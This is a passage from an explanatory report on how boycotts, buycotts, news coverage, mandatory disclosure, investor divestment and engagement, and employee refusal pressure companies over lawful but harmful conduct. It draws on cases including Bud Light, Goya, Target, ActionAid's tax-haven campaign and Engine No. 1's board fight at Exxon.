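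King's 2011 study of boycotts found that the target's share price fell by an average of 0.46 per cent when newspapers first reported the boycott. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points, so the shares of many targets will have risen. When a newspaper returned to the story, the shares fell further if earlier coverage had been heavy. Companies ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies lost less at first, but the highest-ranked also attracted more press coverage afterwards.

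Other researchers disagree about whether boycotts raise or lower the target's market value. *The Financial Impact of Boycotts and Threats of Boycott* (Koku, Akhigbe and Springer, 1997) found that targets' value rose on the day of the boycott. *The Impact Of Consumer Boycotts On The Stock Prices Of Target Firms* (White and Kare) found that stock prices fell when activists announced a boycott and rose when they called it off. *On the effectiveness of consumer boycotts organized through the internet* (Koku, 2012) found no significant reaction to 63 boycotts that individuals launched online.

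King suggests that one possible reason for share prices to rise is that a boycott can publicise a practice, such as cheap labour, that activists dislike but investors find attractive. An average effect this small could also switch between positive and negative depending on which boycotts and dates a study uses. Investors therefore can't be counted on to punish a boycotted company.

Boycotts can also damage a company's relations with politicians. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research showing that politicians return a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after it is boycotted. A company that depends on political access may want to settle for that reason alone, even if its customers have not noticed the dispute.

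### Buycotts and divided customers

When a company's conduct divides the public, a call for a boycott can bring it new customers. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a buycott, deliberately buying extra Goya products to support the company. More than 1,500 media stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

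The press coverage gave a misleading picture of sales. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, studied the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products at least once in 2019 or 2020. Over the two weeks after the remarks, sales rose by 22 per cent overall and by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. First-time customers made up 16.9 per cent of buyers. Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, did not significantly reduce their purchases. INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* mentions a small, temporary fall in heavily Democratic counties. The overall increase also disappeared within three weeks.

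Goya's critics were at a disadvantage because only the 7 per cent of American households that regularly bought its products could withhold purchases, whereas anyone could join the buycott by buying a can of beans. Some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning, also have no close equivalent. The controversy briefly made the conduct more profitable, which means that R, the cost of the public's reaction in the background section's inequality, was negative during that time.

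In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light paid for a social media promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales over the next three months were about 28 per cent lower than in the same period of earlier years. They fell by about 32 per cent in more Republican counties and 22 per cent in more Democratic ones. In the last quarter of 2023 sales were still down by 32 per cent. Brauwelt, a brewing trade magazine, put the brand owner's lost revenue that year at more than $1 billion.

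Bud Light drinkers gave up little by switching. Coors Light and Miller Light were on the same shelves, and people in informal taste tests struggled to tell the three apart. Among loyal customers who left, 38 per cent moved to Coors and 23 per cent to Miller. People also drink beer in company, and social drinkers were more likely to stop buying Bud Light than people who mostly drank in private. This fits the earlier inequality, since switching was easy and drinkers had a strong personal reason to do it.

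Shops and bars then made the boycott harder to reverse. As sales fell, they gave Bud Light less shelf space and fewer taps, so even people with no opinion about the promotion were less likely to buy it. Liaukonyte and colleagues think this is why sales in Democratic counties fell further over time.

Bud Light did not benefit from a buycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this to a statement by the American chief executive, Brendan Whitworth. The company later put the managers responsible for the promotion on leave. People who had liked the promotion had little reason to reward a company that was backing away from it.

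Wang, one of the store-visit researchers, told the University of Iowa that the retailer Target lost shoppers who support LGBTQ rights after it scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups. In January 2025 the company also ended its diversity programme, and activists called for boycotts. By the end of February it had lost about $12.4 billion in market value, according to *Target faces renewed backlash after stocking Halloween costume with 'minstrel show features'* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang also mentions a perception that the quality of its stores and goods had declined, so the boycotts cannot account for all of the company's difficulties.

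Target's comparable sales, which cover established stores and online channels, fell by 2.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. They have since recovered. ABC News' *Target will take momentum from strong third quarter into the holiday shopping season* (2026) gives increases of 5.6, 3.8 and 5.6 per cent for the first three quarters of 2026. Third-quarter sales were therefore about 2.7 per cent above their 2024 level, before adjusting for inflation. The company credits new products, faster delivery and price cuts.

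Some of the organisers have not given up. In June, *Target's sales may be up, but Nekima Levy Armstrong says the boycott isn't over* (Wicker, 2026) reported that Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who has campaigned against the company, considered the boycott far from finished. In August Target withdrew a children's costume that critics compared to racist minstrel caricatures, and apologised. The quarter that included this controversy was one of the company's best in years. Target had responded quickly to the criticism, but withdrawing an offensive product is much easier than reversing a corporate policy.

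A boycott can also punish conduct that many people consider good, as the Bud Light boycott did. Boycotters often disagree about what good conduct is, which complicates Elhauge's case for social pressure. In King's data for 1990 to 2005, religious grievances were the most common reason for a boycott, at 23 per cent, ahead of racial discrimination at 13 per cent and environmental concerns at 11 per cent. In 1990, for example, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered offensive. After two months the company paid for national newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

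## News coverage and published records

In the boycotts King studied, companies were more likely to give in when the press covered the dispute heavily. Publicity can also restrain a company that nobody is boycotting, partly because it gives people information that would be hard to gather on their own. To find out whether a nearby factory is polluting a river, a resident would have to test the water, trace the pollution to its source and look up what the factory's permit allows. A newspaper can do that work once for thousands of readers.

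Readers of a published story also learn that other people know about the problem. An employee who notices that a workplace is dangerous may be afraid to complain alone. After a front-page story, the employee knows that colleagues, the union and local politicians have probably read about it too. That makes it easier to act together, even if the story contained nothing new. A politician can also ignore a private letter more safely than a scandal that voters are discussing.

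In the background section's inequality, publicity raises q, the chance that outsiders learn of the conduct and react. It can also raise p, the chance of a legal penalty, because regulators follow the news too. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret, since a company that cleans up after bad press may fear its customers, its inspectors or a change in the law, and fear of inspectors does not prevent lawful harm.

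Some of the information comes from journalists and some from records that companies must publish by law. Journalists explain why a story matters, but they can investigate only a few companies. Compulsory records cover every company above a certain size, including many that no reporter has thought about. But nobody has to read them, and a list of subsidiaries or chemicals means little to most people until someone interprets it.

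### A charity's campaign against tax havens

Tax avoidance is a useful test because much of it is legal. A multinational can often cut its tax bill by booking profits in a subsidiary in a tax haven, a country that charges little or no tax. In 2012 the press reported that Starbucks was paying no corporation tax in Britain despite strong sales growth there. The company had apparently complied with British tax law, but after boycotts and criticism from members of Parliament it offered to pay £10 million voluntarily.

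A campaign by the anti-poverty charity ActionAid gives a better idea of how large companies generally respond. The Companies Act 2006 requires British companies to disclose the name and location of every subsidiary. In 2010 ActionAid found that about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had not done so. Companies House, the official registry, was not enforcing the rule, and the maximum initial fine was only £1,000 for the company and for each officer at fault. ActionAid asked the registry to act and threatened the companies with bad publicity. Nearly all complied within two years, and ActionAid publicised the finding that 98 of the 100 had subsidiaries in tax havens.

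Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2014), in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior*, compared companies that had failed to disclose some subsidiaries with those that had always followed the disclosure rule. They reasoned that a company that hides its subsidiaries probably has more to fear from exposure. They measured each company's effective tax rate (its tax expense as a share of pre-tax profit) minus Britain's official corporate tax rate, which changed over the period. ActionAid's campaign had exposed 34 of the 72 companies in the sample.

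After the campaign began, the exposed companies' effective tax rates rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to other companies' rates. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) reports that the version published in 2016 lowered this estimate to about 2.7 points. For the median exposed company, with a profit of £618 million, the first estimate amounts to an extra £23 million in tax a year and the second to £17 million.

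These estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. In the 2014 version, the exposed companies' average rate hardly moved, going from 0.4 points below the official rate before the campaign to 0.6 points below it afterwards. The other companies' average fell from 2.7 points above the official rate to 2.0 points below. The campaign therefore raised the exposed companies' taxes only if their rates would otherwise have fallen similarly. The two groups had followed similar trends in 2008 and 2009, which gives this assumption some support. A gap of about 5 points then opened in 2010 and lasted through 2012.

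The companies seem to have changed their conduct as well as their reporting. In the year after the campaign, the exposed companies were less likely than the others to put new subsidiaries in tax havens. The rise in tax rates was statistically significant only among companies that had reduced their use of small havens, where few businesses have real operations.

The law had a limited role. Leaving subsidiaries off the list was illegal, but a £1,000 fine was too small to deter companies of this size, and owning a subsidiary in a tax haven is legal. ActionAid did not try to separate subsidiaries that existed to avoid tax from those with an ordinary business purpose. Dyreng and colleagues doubt that tax authorities forced the change, because cases against multinationals take years, but the companies may have feared future investigations. The effect was also stronger in politically sensitive industries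 such as defence, tobacco and pharmaceuticals, so managers may have worried about governments at least as much as about shoppers.

### Tax records that companies must publish

Most attempts to reduce tax avoidance through publicity have had little success. *Corporate Tax Disclosure*, a review by Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2023), found little evidence that disclosure rules raise more revenue. In work covered by the review, Chen, Schuchard and Stomberg found that companies did not change their effective tax rates after negative press coverage of their taxes. A 2016 British rule requiring large companies to describe their tax strategies had no detectable effect on their taxes either. When Australia began publishing figures from large companies' tax returns, some companies reported less income to stay below the threshold for publication.

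Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod found that investors reacted negatively to public disclosure of corporate tax information, most likely because they expected a political backlash rather than a loss of customers. If so, tax disclosure works partly through the threat of new law, which can restrain conduct that is still legal.

A European Union directive agreed in 2021 makes it easier to separate the effects of publicity from those of enforcement. Multinationals with revenue above €750 million had been reporting their profits and taxes to tax authorities country by country since 2016. The directive requires about 6,000 of them to start publishing such figures by the end of 2026. Tax authorities already have this information, so any change in behaviour should come from other people seeing it.

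Soffe and Incerti examined listed European companies from 2019 to 2023, before almost any of them had to publish. They found no overall effect, but large energy, utility and real estate companies, whose sectors face heavy media scrutiny, raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 points relative to smaller companies. The increase was concentrated among companies with ESG ratings, which the researchers treat as a sign that a company cares about its reputation. Large banks, which the directive exempts, reduced their rates by more than 7 points.

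An effect that appears in some industries but not overall may be due to chance or to other events. European governments introduced windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022, though these can't explain the increase in real estate. Large companies also faced a new global minimum tax, agreed in 2021, but so did the banks, whose rates fell. Soffe and Incerti think the banks took advantage of reduced scrutiny as campaign groups turned to other industries. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, once had a website that tracked the taxes of Europe's largest banks, but the site's address now leads to a gaming platform.

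### What happens when a local newspaper closes

Researchers can also measure the influence of the press by studying what companies do after a newspaper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines 33 closures of American daily newspapers. It compares violations at 1,357 nearby facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, with violations at facilities in places that had not lost a newspaper. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent.

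The two figures may describe the same change, even though the first is much smaller. Most facilities have no violations in most years, so the researchers added one to each count and each penalty before taking logarithms. Suppose that 1.6 per cent of facilities went from no violations in a year to one, with a penalty of $15,000, about the median. The average logarithm would rise by 0.011 for violations and 0.15 for penalties, almost exactly what the study found. Because the average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, the number of violations would rise by about 10 per cent. This explanation would also undercut the researchers' suggestion that violations became more serious.

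A struggling local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to break rules. To check this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from local papers, and again found more violations. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, where a closure removes the most scrutiny.

All of these violations led to legal penalties, so the law was still being enforced after the newspapers had gone. The number of workplace safety inspections did not change significantly. But the companies escaped the publicity. Talking Biz News quotes Heese as saying that if the local media ignore a violation, "you can pay the penalty to regulators without it affecting your reputation".

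### Toxic releases as a public record

Heese and colleagues also looked at pollution that may have been legal. Since the late 1980s, many American industrial facilities have had to report their annual releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public Environmental Protection Agency database. A facility may have had a permit for everything it reported, so a release in the inventory is not necessarily a violation.

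Reported releases fell in the inventory's early years, but this is weak evidence that publication made factories cleaner. Companies estimate many of the figures themselves, and other pollution rules were becoming stricter at the time. A whole class of factories also had to start reporting at once, which left few similar factories for comparison.

At 862 facilities that appeared in both the inventory and the violations data, a newspaper closure increased reported toxic releases by about 18.3 per cent. Facilities still had to report their releases after the newspaper closed, and anyone could still look up the figures. This suggests that a public database restrains pollution much better when a local reporter might read it.

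Some of the increase could also come from more accurate reporting, if factories understated their releases while the newspaper was operating and stopped doing so after it closed. In that case, the newspaper had affected the factories' reports more than their actual releases.

### Press releases about workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cannot visit most of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than one per cent of them. In 2009 OSHA began to use publicity more systematically, sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 that April, the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

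Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's fine cutoff for press releases to measure how other employers responded to the publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first, so any later difference in how their neighbours behave is likely to come from the publicity. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles.

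Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate in an earlier draft was 40 or more, so the number depends heavily on how it is calculated. Neighbouring workplaces also had fewer injuries, which shows that the press releases changed more than paperwork.

Johnson found that safety improved only in areas where unions were strong, which is hard to explain if neighbouring employers had simply learned that OSHA was imposing large fines and feared an inspection. Workers can use a press release as evidence when they demand safer conditions, and a strong union makes those demands harder to refuse. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson also reported larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers.

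This is strong evidence that publicity makes enforcement more effective, but OSHA could issue these press releases only because it had a law to enforce and inspectors to find the violations. Criticism of lawful conduct can have much less effect. According to Heese and colleagues, Core, Guay and Larcker found that companies did not change executive pay in response to press coverage.

### Which companies escape attention

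Reporters tend to write about companies their readers have heard of. After newspapers closed, violations rose mainly at facilities belonging to large companies or those that the local press had covered most, probably because obscure companies had received little scrutiny to begin with. Compulsory records also get uneven attention, because campaigners can study only a few of the thousands of companies that publish them.

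Newspapers also depend on the companies they cover. American local papers get about 60 per cent of their revenue from advertising, and Gurun and Butler, cited by Heese and colleagues, found that these papers report too favourably on local companies. Shapira and Zingales found that the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over pollution, and they attribute this reluctance to DuPont's advertising and financial support. A large employer can also have many supporters among a paper's readers. National newspapers are less exposed to these pressures, but they rely on local ones for credible information about local misconduct.

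Many stories about lawful conduct depend on leaks, because no prosecutor is collecting documents. Journalists then have to decide how much to publish. Hoopes and colleagues report that *The New York Times* obtained an 85-page report on the tax practices of the machinery maker Caterpillar but left out much of the private information in it. Reporters spent months analysing the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies. The 488 companies directly linked to the revelations lost about 0.6 per cent of their market value.

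A leak can even reassure investors. The LuxLeaks documents revealed private tax rulings that Luxembourg had given to multinationals. Politicians and the press were highly critical, but Nesbitt, Outslay and Persson found that investors, on average, reacted positively to news that a company was in the leak. They think the rulings reassured investors that the company's tax arrangements were lawful, because a government had approved them in advance.

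Fewer reporters are now available to do this work. According to Heese and colleagues, the circulation of American local newspapers fell by nearly half in the two decades to 2021. Their results suggest that further closures will do more harm as more places are left with a single paper. Online attention did not seem to make up for the closures, at least up to 2017, because the number of Google searches for a company had no measurable relationship with its violations.

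## How investors press companies

Rio Tinto's shareholders helped force out three executives after the blast at Juukan Gorge by putting pressure on the board, without having to sell their shares. Using shares to vote and negotiate is called engagement. Other investors sell their shares, or refuse to buy any, because they object to what a company does, which is called divestment. Investors can do either over conduct that is legal.

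### Why selling shares barely raises a company's costs

When an investor sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses cash. Divestment can still hurt the company indirectly. If many investors refuse to own its shares, the others have to hold more of them, which they will do only at a lower price. Suppose investors expect a share to earn $5 a year indefinitely. At a price of $100 the buyer's return is 5 per cent, but at $80 it is 6.25 per cent. That return is the company's cost of capital, because anyone who supplies new money will want at least as much. The company will now reject a project returning 6 per cent that it would have accepted before, so it should grow more slowly.

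Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that this effect is far too small to change what companies do. An earlier presentation by Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) gives a formula for how much divestment widens the gap in the cost of capital between "dirty" companies, which some investors refuse to own, and "clean" ones:

change in the gap ≈ MRP × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

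MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset. V is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value. γ is the fraction of all invested wealth held by people who refuse to own dirty shares. ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, which would be 1 if they always moved together.

For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6 per cent. They count companies as dirty if a widely used ethical index leaves them out, which gives a V of 27 per cent. About 2 per cent of the money in mutual funds is in ESG funds, and the correlation is 0.93:

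6% × 0.27 × (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.004%

This is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On a $1 billion project, it would add roughly $44,000 a year to the return investors require.

The result is so small partly because the 2 per cent of investors who sell leave few shares for the other 98 per cent to absorb. Dirty and clean shares also tend to rise and fall together, so an ordinary investor can hold slightly more dirty shares and fewer clean ones without much extra risk, and will do so for a tiny discount. If ESG investors owned 33 per cent of the market, the highest estimate Berk and van Binsbergen found, the formula would give about 11 basis points. They think these investors would need to own more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

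They also checked what happened when companies joined or left the ethical index. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits Krüger, Derrien and colleagues' finding that lower earnings forecasts, rather than a higher discount rate, explained most of the fall in share prices after ESG news.

The formula describes large, liquid stock markets, where replacement buyers are easy to find. Loans are different because companies must return to lenders as old debts fall due, and only a few banks may be willing to finance something like a coal plant. Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* found that when banks adopted policies against lending to coal, the affected companies could replace little of the money elsewhere. Their power plants were more likely to close, and the policies prevented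 an estimated 0.62 gigatonnes of emissions. Similarly, research described by Columbia Business School found that "sin" companies, such as tobacco and gambling firms, paid more for new debt, but found no sign that they paid more for new equity.

### South Africa and the risk of making polluters worse

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined the boycott of apartheid South Africa, which campaigners often cite as proof that divestment works. It found that announcements of new sanctions laws, shareholder pressure and company withdrawals had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

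The boycott was a weak test of financial pressure, however, because these companies did so little of their business in South Africa. They could leave without losing much, and investors had no reason to mark their shares down heavily if they stayed. The study also measured only financial effects, so it does not show whether the campaign isolated the South African government politically.

If divestment did make capital expensive for polluters, it could backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that when polluting companies' financing costs rose, they emitted more greenhouse gas per unit of output. Cleaner production usually costs a lot upfront and pays off slowly, which makes it a poor choice for a company short of money. For example, a cement maker might consider a $100 million kiln that would save it $12 million a year indefinitely. At a 10 per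 cent cost of capital, those savings are worth $120 million, so the kiln is a good investment. At 13 per cent, they are worth only about $92 million, so the company will keep its old kiln.

Cheap financing for clean companies reduces pollution very little, because they have so little to cut. In a 2024 draft, Hartzmark and Shue compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a building materials company that emitted about 5.1 million. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, Martin Marietta could match the reduction by cutting its own by less than 1 per cent. Yet ESG funds tend to reward percentage cuts, so they favour companies like Travelers.

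Few changes in financing costs come from divestment, so the researchers had to study other changes, such as those that follow good or bad years for a whole industry, and assume that companies would react to divestment in the same way. They also measure emissions per unit of output rather than total emissions. A company that cannot raise money will eventually shrink, and its total emissions will fall even if it emits more per unit, which may be why the coal policies reduced emissions. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that selling shares hardly changes the cost of capital, divestment can't make polluters much dirtier either.

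### Divestment as a public statement

Supporters of divestment often say that its purpose is political. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, argue that a well-publicised sale signals to politicians, customers and other investors that an industry is losing public acceptance. Investors then expect stricter regulation, and the shares of every company exposed to it fall, including companies from which no one has divested.

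Ireland's parliament voted in January 2017 for a bill requiring the state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings, and adopted the law on 12 July 2018. The fund had only €72 million in such companies. But the shares of the 40 American companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves fell relative to their expected path, by an average of 3.4 per cent over seven days around the 2017 vote and 4.1 per cent over seven days around the law's adoption. The Irish fund owned shares in only 16 of these companies. In 2021 Ireland adopted a climate law with binding targets for the whole economy.

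Selling €72 million of shares could not have caused losses on that scale, and Ireland's decision to sell may not have caused them either. The researchers adjusted for movements in the world stock market but not for the oil price, which fell by almost 7 per cent on 11 July 2018, inside the second window. However, high-carbon companies in general also lost 1.7 per cent, which cheaper oil explains less well. *Economics and Climate Justice Activism* also tested how divestment events affected fossil fuel share prices and found no significant financial damage.

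The evidence on public debate is mixed too. Schifeling and Hoffman analysed 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015 and reported in The Conversation that the divestment campaign had spread rapidly in the media and helped bring ideas such as a carbon tax into the mainstream. But in survey experiments in the United States, India and South Africa, telling people about fossil fuel divestment hardly changed their support for climate policy. The campaign may therefore have influenced journalists and politicians more than the general public.

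The threat of divestment can also give negotiations a deadline. The Church of England's investment bodies set a five-year programme of engagement with oil and gas companies in 2018. In 2023 the Church Commissioners, who manage its endowment, excluded Exxon, Shell, BP and eight others because none had aligned itself with the Paris climate agreement. They said they would reconsider if a company changed course. Becht (2025), in *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, calls the choice between selling and engagement a false dichotomy because a company has more reason to listen to a shareholder who might publicly leave. Becht also asks why several American states have passed laws against divestment if it does not work. Politicians may be responding to the insult of divestment, whatever its financial effect.

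### Private negotiation

Investors mostly engage with companies through private meetings and letters, so researchers need access to investors' own records. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large investor's dealings with 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009. The investor made 2,152 attempts to get companies to change something, each of which could involve several rounds of contact, and 18 per cent succeeded. The success rate was 24 per cent for corporate governance, such as how a board is run, and 13 per cent for environmental and social matters. Successful attempts took about a year and a half on average.

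Companies with more reason to worry about their reputation were more likely to agree to an investor's requests, especially on environmental and social issues. Investors also succeeded more often when other investors or outside groups joined in. In the year after the first contact, the shares of companies that agreed rose by 7.1 per cent more than those of similar-sized companies. Share prices did not react when the investor failed.

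*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) examines 31 joint projects run through the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported network, in which 224 investment organisations approached 960 companies in 63 countries. Of the 1,077 engagements with a recorded outcome, 52.7 per cent succeeded. Having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23 to 31 per cent, probably because joint campaigns have the same free-rider problem as boycotts.

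The two studies cover different companies and requests, so the difference between 18 and 52.7 per cent does not show that joint action is three times as effective. Investors also choose what to ask for. A request to publish an environmental policy is much easier to grant than a request to close a profitable mine, but each counts as one success if granted.

The share price gains also cast doubt on how far engagement can restrain lawful harm. Dimson and colleagues see them as evidence that responsible investing need not sacrifice returns. But if successful requests tend to make companies more valuable, investors may mostly be asking for changes that were worth making anyway. Their success with such requests is little evidence of what they would do if the harm were profitable and stopping it would cost them money.

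### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

Shareholders who fail in private can try to replace the board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, nominated four candidates to the board of the oil company Exxon, arguing that the company was failing to prepare for a shift away from fossil fuels. The fund had spent about $35 million on a stake of roughly 0.02 per cent. Fortune (2021) reported that two of the fund's candidates had won seats at the annual meeting in May, and that shareholders had passed two proposals for Exxon to disclose more about its lobbying. A third won a seat once the count was complete.

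Engine No. 1 could not have won seats on ExxonMobil's board with its own votes alone. According to Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021), it won largely because BlackRock, State Street and other big institutions supported it, and Exxon's uneven financial results also counted against management. An investor who cared nothing about the climate could have voted for the new directors because the old ones had made poor investments.

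The new directors held three of 12 seats, and people disagreed about what they had achieved. Two years later, Sustainable Investor quoted Andrew Logan of Ceres, an American investor network, as saying that the vote had had "a material impact on Exxon's climate approach". Logan said that for 20 years Exxon had refused to set even a simple target for reducing emissions, and that it had not let its largest investors meet the board.

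But Exxon's main business kept growing. In 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn’t* (2024) describes the company as increasing its commitment to fossil fuels. Oil prices had risen sharply in 2022, which weakened the financial argument that had won over many shareholders in 2021. Exxon has continued some low-carbon work. In September 2026 Texas regulators approved its project to store carbon dioxide underground, according to World Oil's *RRC’s Christian opposes ExxonMobil Rose CCS permit over safety, subsidy concerns* (2026). Nobody can know how much of this Exxon would have done with its old board.

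Exxon has also made itself harder to challenge. In January 2024 it sued two investor groups to keep their proposal on emissions off the ballot, and they withdrew it. It has since introduced a programme that lets small shareholders have their votes cast automatically as the board recommends. A police pension fund sued over the programme, and Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* reports that a New Jersey judge transferred the case to Texas. Exxon was also moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas, with effect from 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ExxonMobil To Complete Redomiciliation To Texas On July 1* (2026). A 2025 law there lets companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the company.

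### Owners of the whole market

BlackRock and State Street run index funds, which own a small part of almost every large listed company. In theory, this gives the funds' investors a selfish reason to care about the harm a company does to third parties, because many of those third parties are other companies they partly own.

Suppose an index fund owns 2 per cent of every listed company. A chemical maker saves $100 million by lawfully releasing waste that costs fisheries, water companies and insurers $300 million. An investor who owns only the chemical maker benefits from the release. The index fund gains $2 million on the chemical maker and loses $6 million on the others, so its investors would be $4 million better off if the release stopped. Similarly, the electroplating company that Karpoff and colleagues described would have to consider the losses of the fishermen downstream if its shareholders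 also owned the fishing business.

The fund's manager has much less reason to act than its investors. If the annual fee is 0.05 per cent of assets, recovering the $4 million would earn the manager an extra $2,000 a year, which would not pay for one serious meeting with the chemical company. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without doing anything. The manager would also have to work out who is losing money and how much, which is difficult when the damage is as diffuse as air pollution. Even a diligent manager would have no financial reason to count harm to people or wildlife that does not reduce a listed company's profits.

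Investment managers benefit from being seen to act. Dimson and colleagues found that managers attracted more money from clients after successful joint engagements, and that those with experience of leading them attracted even more. But only 90 of the 224 organisations had ever led one, and those already leading one were less likely to take on another. The incentive also depends on clients wanting such campaigns. A manager whose largest clients include pension funds in oil-producing states may lose more business than it gains.

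### The retreat of investor climate alliances

Joint action by investors has become much riskier in the United States since 2024. In November of that year, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and drive up prices. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The allegation turns the argument for whole-market ownership against the owners, because an investor with shares in every coal company can gain from asking them all to produce less, whether the aim is a safer climate or a higher price. A climate motive does not exempt such a request from competition law.

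Banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance at about the same time. The United Nations convened the alliance in 2021, and its members committed to aligning their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, several big European banks followed, and the alliance ceased operations in October 2025. Individual banks can still refuse to finance coal. But if bank policies worked because coal companies could not find other lenders, those policies will work less well as more banks become willing to lend.

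Shareholder proposals have also lost some of their legal protection. American rules let even fairly small shareholders put a proposal, usually advisory, in the voting papers a company sends its shareholders. Companies that wanted to leave one out normally asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether they objected. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had made it harder to exclude proposals on issues of broad social importance. That November they announced they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season, so companies could rely on their own judgement and shareholders who disagreed might have to go to court. Support for environmental and social proposals had already fallen well below its 2021 peak.

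In October 2026 the SEC took the unusual step of publishing a report on its investigation of big fund managers and public pension funds that had challenged Exxon. Kusnetz (2026), in *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil*, describes the report as part of a wider effort to discourage investors from campaigning on climate change. Engine No. 1 won its board seats at Exxon with the votes of institutions like these. A similar campaign would now have to convince them of its financial case and also persuade them to accept a legal risk.

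## Employees and recruits who refuse

Employees who think their company's conduct is legal but wrong can refuse a particular task, tell outsiders about it, or leave. People the company hopes to hire can also decline to join. Employees have leverage because an experienced engineer who leaves, unlike a shareholder who sells, can take months to replace, and some of the work may not get done in the meantime.

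Refusing a task works best when the company can't do the job without the people refusing and can't easily dismiss them. In 1974 workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to repair jet engines for the Chilean air force, which had taken part in a military coup the year before. The repairs were lawful. They needed specialist skills, and the workers had a strong union. The engines sat at the factory for about four years.

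A single employee with access to documents can expose a company's conduct, but usually risks losing their job. Any effect on the company depends on how the press, customers and investors respond.

A single resignation rarely hurts a large company much, but a mass departure can destroy it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. They had rare skills and job offers from Microsoft, and the board gave in within days. However, they were using their power to bring back their chief executive and save their company, not to prevent a harm.

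A bad reputation can also deter job applicants. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) mention in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data. Tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder.

### Lower pay for work that seems good

People who care about an employer's conduct would presumably accept lower pay from one they approve of. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) tested this on people who were applying for real online work and did not know they were in an experiment.

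The first test used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tasks that take a few minutes. Burbano asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. A randomly chosen wage decided who could do it, so anyone who asked for too much risked missing out. Workers who had read a message about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11 per cent less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for. The difference was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect approval ratings responded most. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of that premium.

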